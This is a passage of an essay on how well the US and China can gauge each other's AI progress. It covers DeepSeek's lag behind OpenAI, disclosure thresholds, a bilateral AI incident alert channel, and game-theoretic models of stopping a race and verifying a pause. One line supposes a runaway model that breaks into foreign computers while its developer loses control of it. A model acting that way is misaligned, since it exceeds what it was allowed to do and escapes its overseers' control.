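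People also misread the gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, but OpenAI had kept o1 secret for ten months before that. OpenAI's true lead was therefore about 14 months minus however long DeepSeek had held R1 back. The four months between releases understated the lead unless DeepSeek had also kept its model secret for at least ten months.

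Some things were hidden, including how many chips DeepSeek owned in total, how it had obtained them and how much it had learned from American models' answers. An intelligence agency might have helped answer those questions, but satellites would not have. At the same estimated 1.4 kilowatts a chip, V3's training cluster drew about three megawatts, too little to stand out from ordinary industrial buildings.

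The public was therefore surprised mostly because it had misread available facts, much as with Sputnik, whose launch American analysts had expected. There may also have been a failure inside the government, but what the intelligence agencies had told officials about DeepSeek isn't publicly known. Either way, allowing for more hidden progress would have been the wrong remedy, because most of the progress that shocked people was not hidden.

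### Proposals for better information

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a specialized body to track adversaries' progress and plan for emergencies, such as a rival reaching AGI or stealing a model's parameters. The proposal assumes that the US government has taken over AGI development. The tracking body would be part of the government's project, which could use a frightening estimate of the rival to justify its own budget, as the Air Force could in 1960. A separate agency that recorded dissents would be safer. DeepSeek's case suggests that much of the agency's work should be reading Chinese technical reports and testing models on the day they are released.

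Disclosure rules are another option. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of certain safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order never required companies to run particular tests or report particular abilities.

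A threshold based on computing power could also miss important models. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. Even if China had imposed the same rule and shared every report with Washington, V3 would not have been covered.

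For the project's own models, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests three triggers for a report: a regular interval (such as every quarter), a set increase in effective compute, and the appearance of a listed ability. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as chips. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic's whenever it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's whenever it grew sixfold. The ability trigger would have been the most useful for a model like V3, but it requires good tests and a developer willing to run them.

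The proposal also borrows from CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for a critical report to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster reporting would help once someone had recognized a danger, but it would not have helped analysts in the 1950s who were confident in a wrong estimate.

Outside testing of internal models, such as METR's, is the most direct way to address hidden progress. But METR has tested models only at American companies. If it publishes its findings, Chinese planners can better account for American secrecy, but American planners learn nothing new about China. Correcting both sides' estimates would require Chinese developers to admit outside testers too.

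### The dialogue and the incident channel

The American and Chinese governments have started to discuss some of this. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Trump and Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to China in May to hold a dialogue on AI. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

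Within a week, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement calls it AI throughout (both statements are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Little is known about how the channel will operate. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kinds of incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. On 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews. A week later, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert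 (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

A working alert channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway system for a deliberate attack. It would do much less to correct perceptions of either side's lead, because it is for reporting accidents rather than abilities. Even an honest alert could be awkward to send, because telling a rival that a model had broken into foreign computers would reveal both what the model could do and that its developer had lost control of it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes theft accusations and mistrust, which make such candour less likely.

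Exchanging testing methods is more promising for measuring the gap, because both sides could then interpret each other's published scores the same way. But either side could share all its methods and still keep the results for its best internal models secret.

### How much trust a stop requires

In the race models, more information can reduce safety, because rivals who learn that they are level may take fewer precautions if a small advantage decides the race. Information about whether a rival has stopped seems more clearly useful, and a simple model supports this.

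Katzke and Futerman treat the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In their illustrative numbers, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing 1. A side that races alone gets 2, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

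10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*)

or when *q* is above one-ninth, about 11 per cent. Verification could then be far from perfect and still work. But both sides in this game choose once, at the same moment, and neither can wait to see what the other does.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop permanently. As in their model of pacing, progress raises a firm's own profits and cuts its rival's, and a disaster would end both firms' profits for good. Here the danger lasts until both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the danger outweighs the profit from going further. The firm that stops first knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

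In the next version, a random delay passes before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has recently stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which both firms would gain by stopping immediately together. They set the discount rate *r* at 0.1, the disaster rate *λ* at 1, the growth in profits from a firm's own progress *α* at 0.5 and the loss from its rival's progress *β* at 0.25. If the average delay is longer than

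(*λ* − *α* + *β*) / (*r* × *α*) = 0.75 / 0.05 = 15 units of time

racing forever is an equilibrium, although stopping together is one too. If it is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still rather stop second, so they may race past the safe point for a while, but not for long if news travels fast.

### When faster detection makes stopping harder

That result assumes each firm knows its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival might be a "crazy" type that never stops. In practice, this type could also describe a government that doesn't believe in the danger. They define trust as the probability *p* that the rival is rational.

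A firm now has four options to compare. Their values depend on the detection rate *ω*, which is 1 divided by the average delay:

- If both firms stop now, each gets *J* = 1/*r* = 10.
- If both race forever, each gets *R* = 1/(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*) = 1.18.
- If a firm stops first, it gets *S*₀ = 1/(*r* + *λ* + *β*) = 0.74 against a rival that never stops. Against a rational rival, which stops when it finds out, it gets *S* = *S*₀ + *ω*(*J* − *S*₀)/(*ω* + *r* + *λ* + *β*).
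- If a firm keeps racing until it learns that its rival has stopped, it gets *W* = (*r* + *ω*)/(*r*(*ω* + *r* + *λ* − *α*)) when the rival has already stopped, and *R* when the rival never does.

An agreement to stop together holds only if keeping it is worth at least as much as waiting for proof:

*pJ* + (1 − *p*)*S*₀ ≥ *pW* + (1 − *p*)*R*

A firm will stop first, without an agreed date, only if that is worth at least as much as racing forever:

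*pS* + (1 − *p*)*S*₀ ≥ *R*

The table applies these formulas to one of the paper's examples, where the odds that a rival is rational are 0.09 (a probability of about 8 per cent).

| Average delay | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 | Stopping together can hold, but so can racing |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Both race forever |
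| 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 | One firm may stop first and the other follow |

With a delay of 4, waiting for proof is unattractive because the danger continues long after the rival has stopped. When the delay falls to 1, a firm can keep racing, collect the extra profit and still stop fairly soon after its rival, so each firm prefers to wait and the agreement collapses. At 0.25, waiting is even more tempting, but a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly, so stopping first is better than an endless race. Fudenberg and Koh find that early stopping disappears when the average delay falls below about 2.3 and becomes possible again below about 0.56.

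These results correspond to three zones of trust, whose boundaries move with the delay:

- **Medium trust.** With a delay of 4, this zone runs from about 7 to 30 per cent. Stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria.
- **Low trust.** With a delay of 1, this zone covers everything below about 11 per cent. Every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- **High trust.** With a delay of 0.25, this zone starts at about 6 per cent. The chance that two rational firms both race forever has an upper limit, which falls as trust rises.

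For the firms in the table, that upper limit is still 56 per cent with a delay of 0.25, and about 30 per cent even if detection is instant. Faster detection therefore makes an early stop possible again, but not likely. Under this arrangement, the firms also no longer stop together on an agreed date.

In this example, faster detection backfires only when trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent. If each firm thinks there is an even chance that its rival is rational, cutting the delay from 4 to 0.25 lowers the upper limit from 19 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The zones start so low because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. If a stop were worth less, it would require more trust.

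If firms were right that their rival had only an 8 per cent chance of being rational, both would be rational less than 1 per cent of the time, and nearly every race would end in disaster regardless of the delay. The result therefore matters most when two rational rivals badly underestimate the chance that the other is rational, which is a realistic worry given the missile gap.

The model is less realistic about stopping and detection. Real developers can restart after stopping, which Fudenberg and Koh say could either prolong a race or help sustain an earlier stop. News in the model is also never wrong, whereas a drop in a real data centre's power use might mean training has stopped or only that the chips are being replaced.

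### Why a pause shortens the warning time

Once a government detects cheating, it needs time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower secretly continued from the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it has less to learn from them as the gap closes.

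But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months even though the gap in ability had not changed. A shorter warning time requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and at some point monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the warning time falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

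Gan's numbers come from an assumed scenario and are not forecasts. But the mechanism seems sound, and it implies that monitoring good enough to start a pause may not be enough to sustain it unless the countries also limit their chips. Extra computing power makes the problem worse when the follower is already strong. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

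### What disclosure gives away

The monitoring cost in Gan's model leaves out what an inspector might learn. Gan draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, as do Katzke and Futerman. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because an inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security.

Gan's equations can give a sense of the danger that inspections will leak the leader's methods. In them, the follower closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap each month by learning from the leader, which alone would halve the distance to a halted leader in 6.5 months. If leaks from inspections raised that rate by half, halving the distance would take about 4.3 months, so the inspections would reduce the warning time they were meant to protect.

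Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about this trade-off. They cite Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and the technology is not integrated into the rest of society. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, partly because its data centres would be unusually large. That is doubtful if the project grows out of today's AI companies, which use the same chips for research and for serving customers. To know what the chips were doing, an inspector would have to look closely at both uses.

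The risk of copying depends on what a developer discloses. Test scores show a rival that something is possible, but not how to do it. Access to a model allows distillation, a published method helps a rival avoid the developer's mistakes, and stolen parameters can give it the whole model. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a 2026 White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. An American company is unlikely to give Chinese inspectors much access while its government believes such theft is happening.

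Proving a very large lead could also provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that could not steal the leading project might try to destroy it. This danger depends on that assumption. Showing a lead of a few months in today's models is much less likely to provoke an attack.

Dated test results from an evaluator whom both sides trust may be the best compromise, because they establish a lower bound on a developer's capabilities without giving its rival access to the model. Anthropic did something close to this when it published detailed results for Mythos Preview, though it ran most of the tests itself. Even such results can help a rival by showing which approach works. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it hid the model's full reasoning to prevent copying, but DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months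 later.
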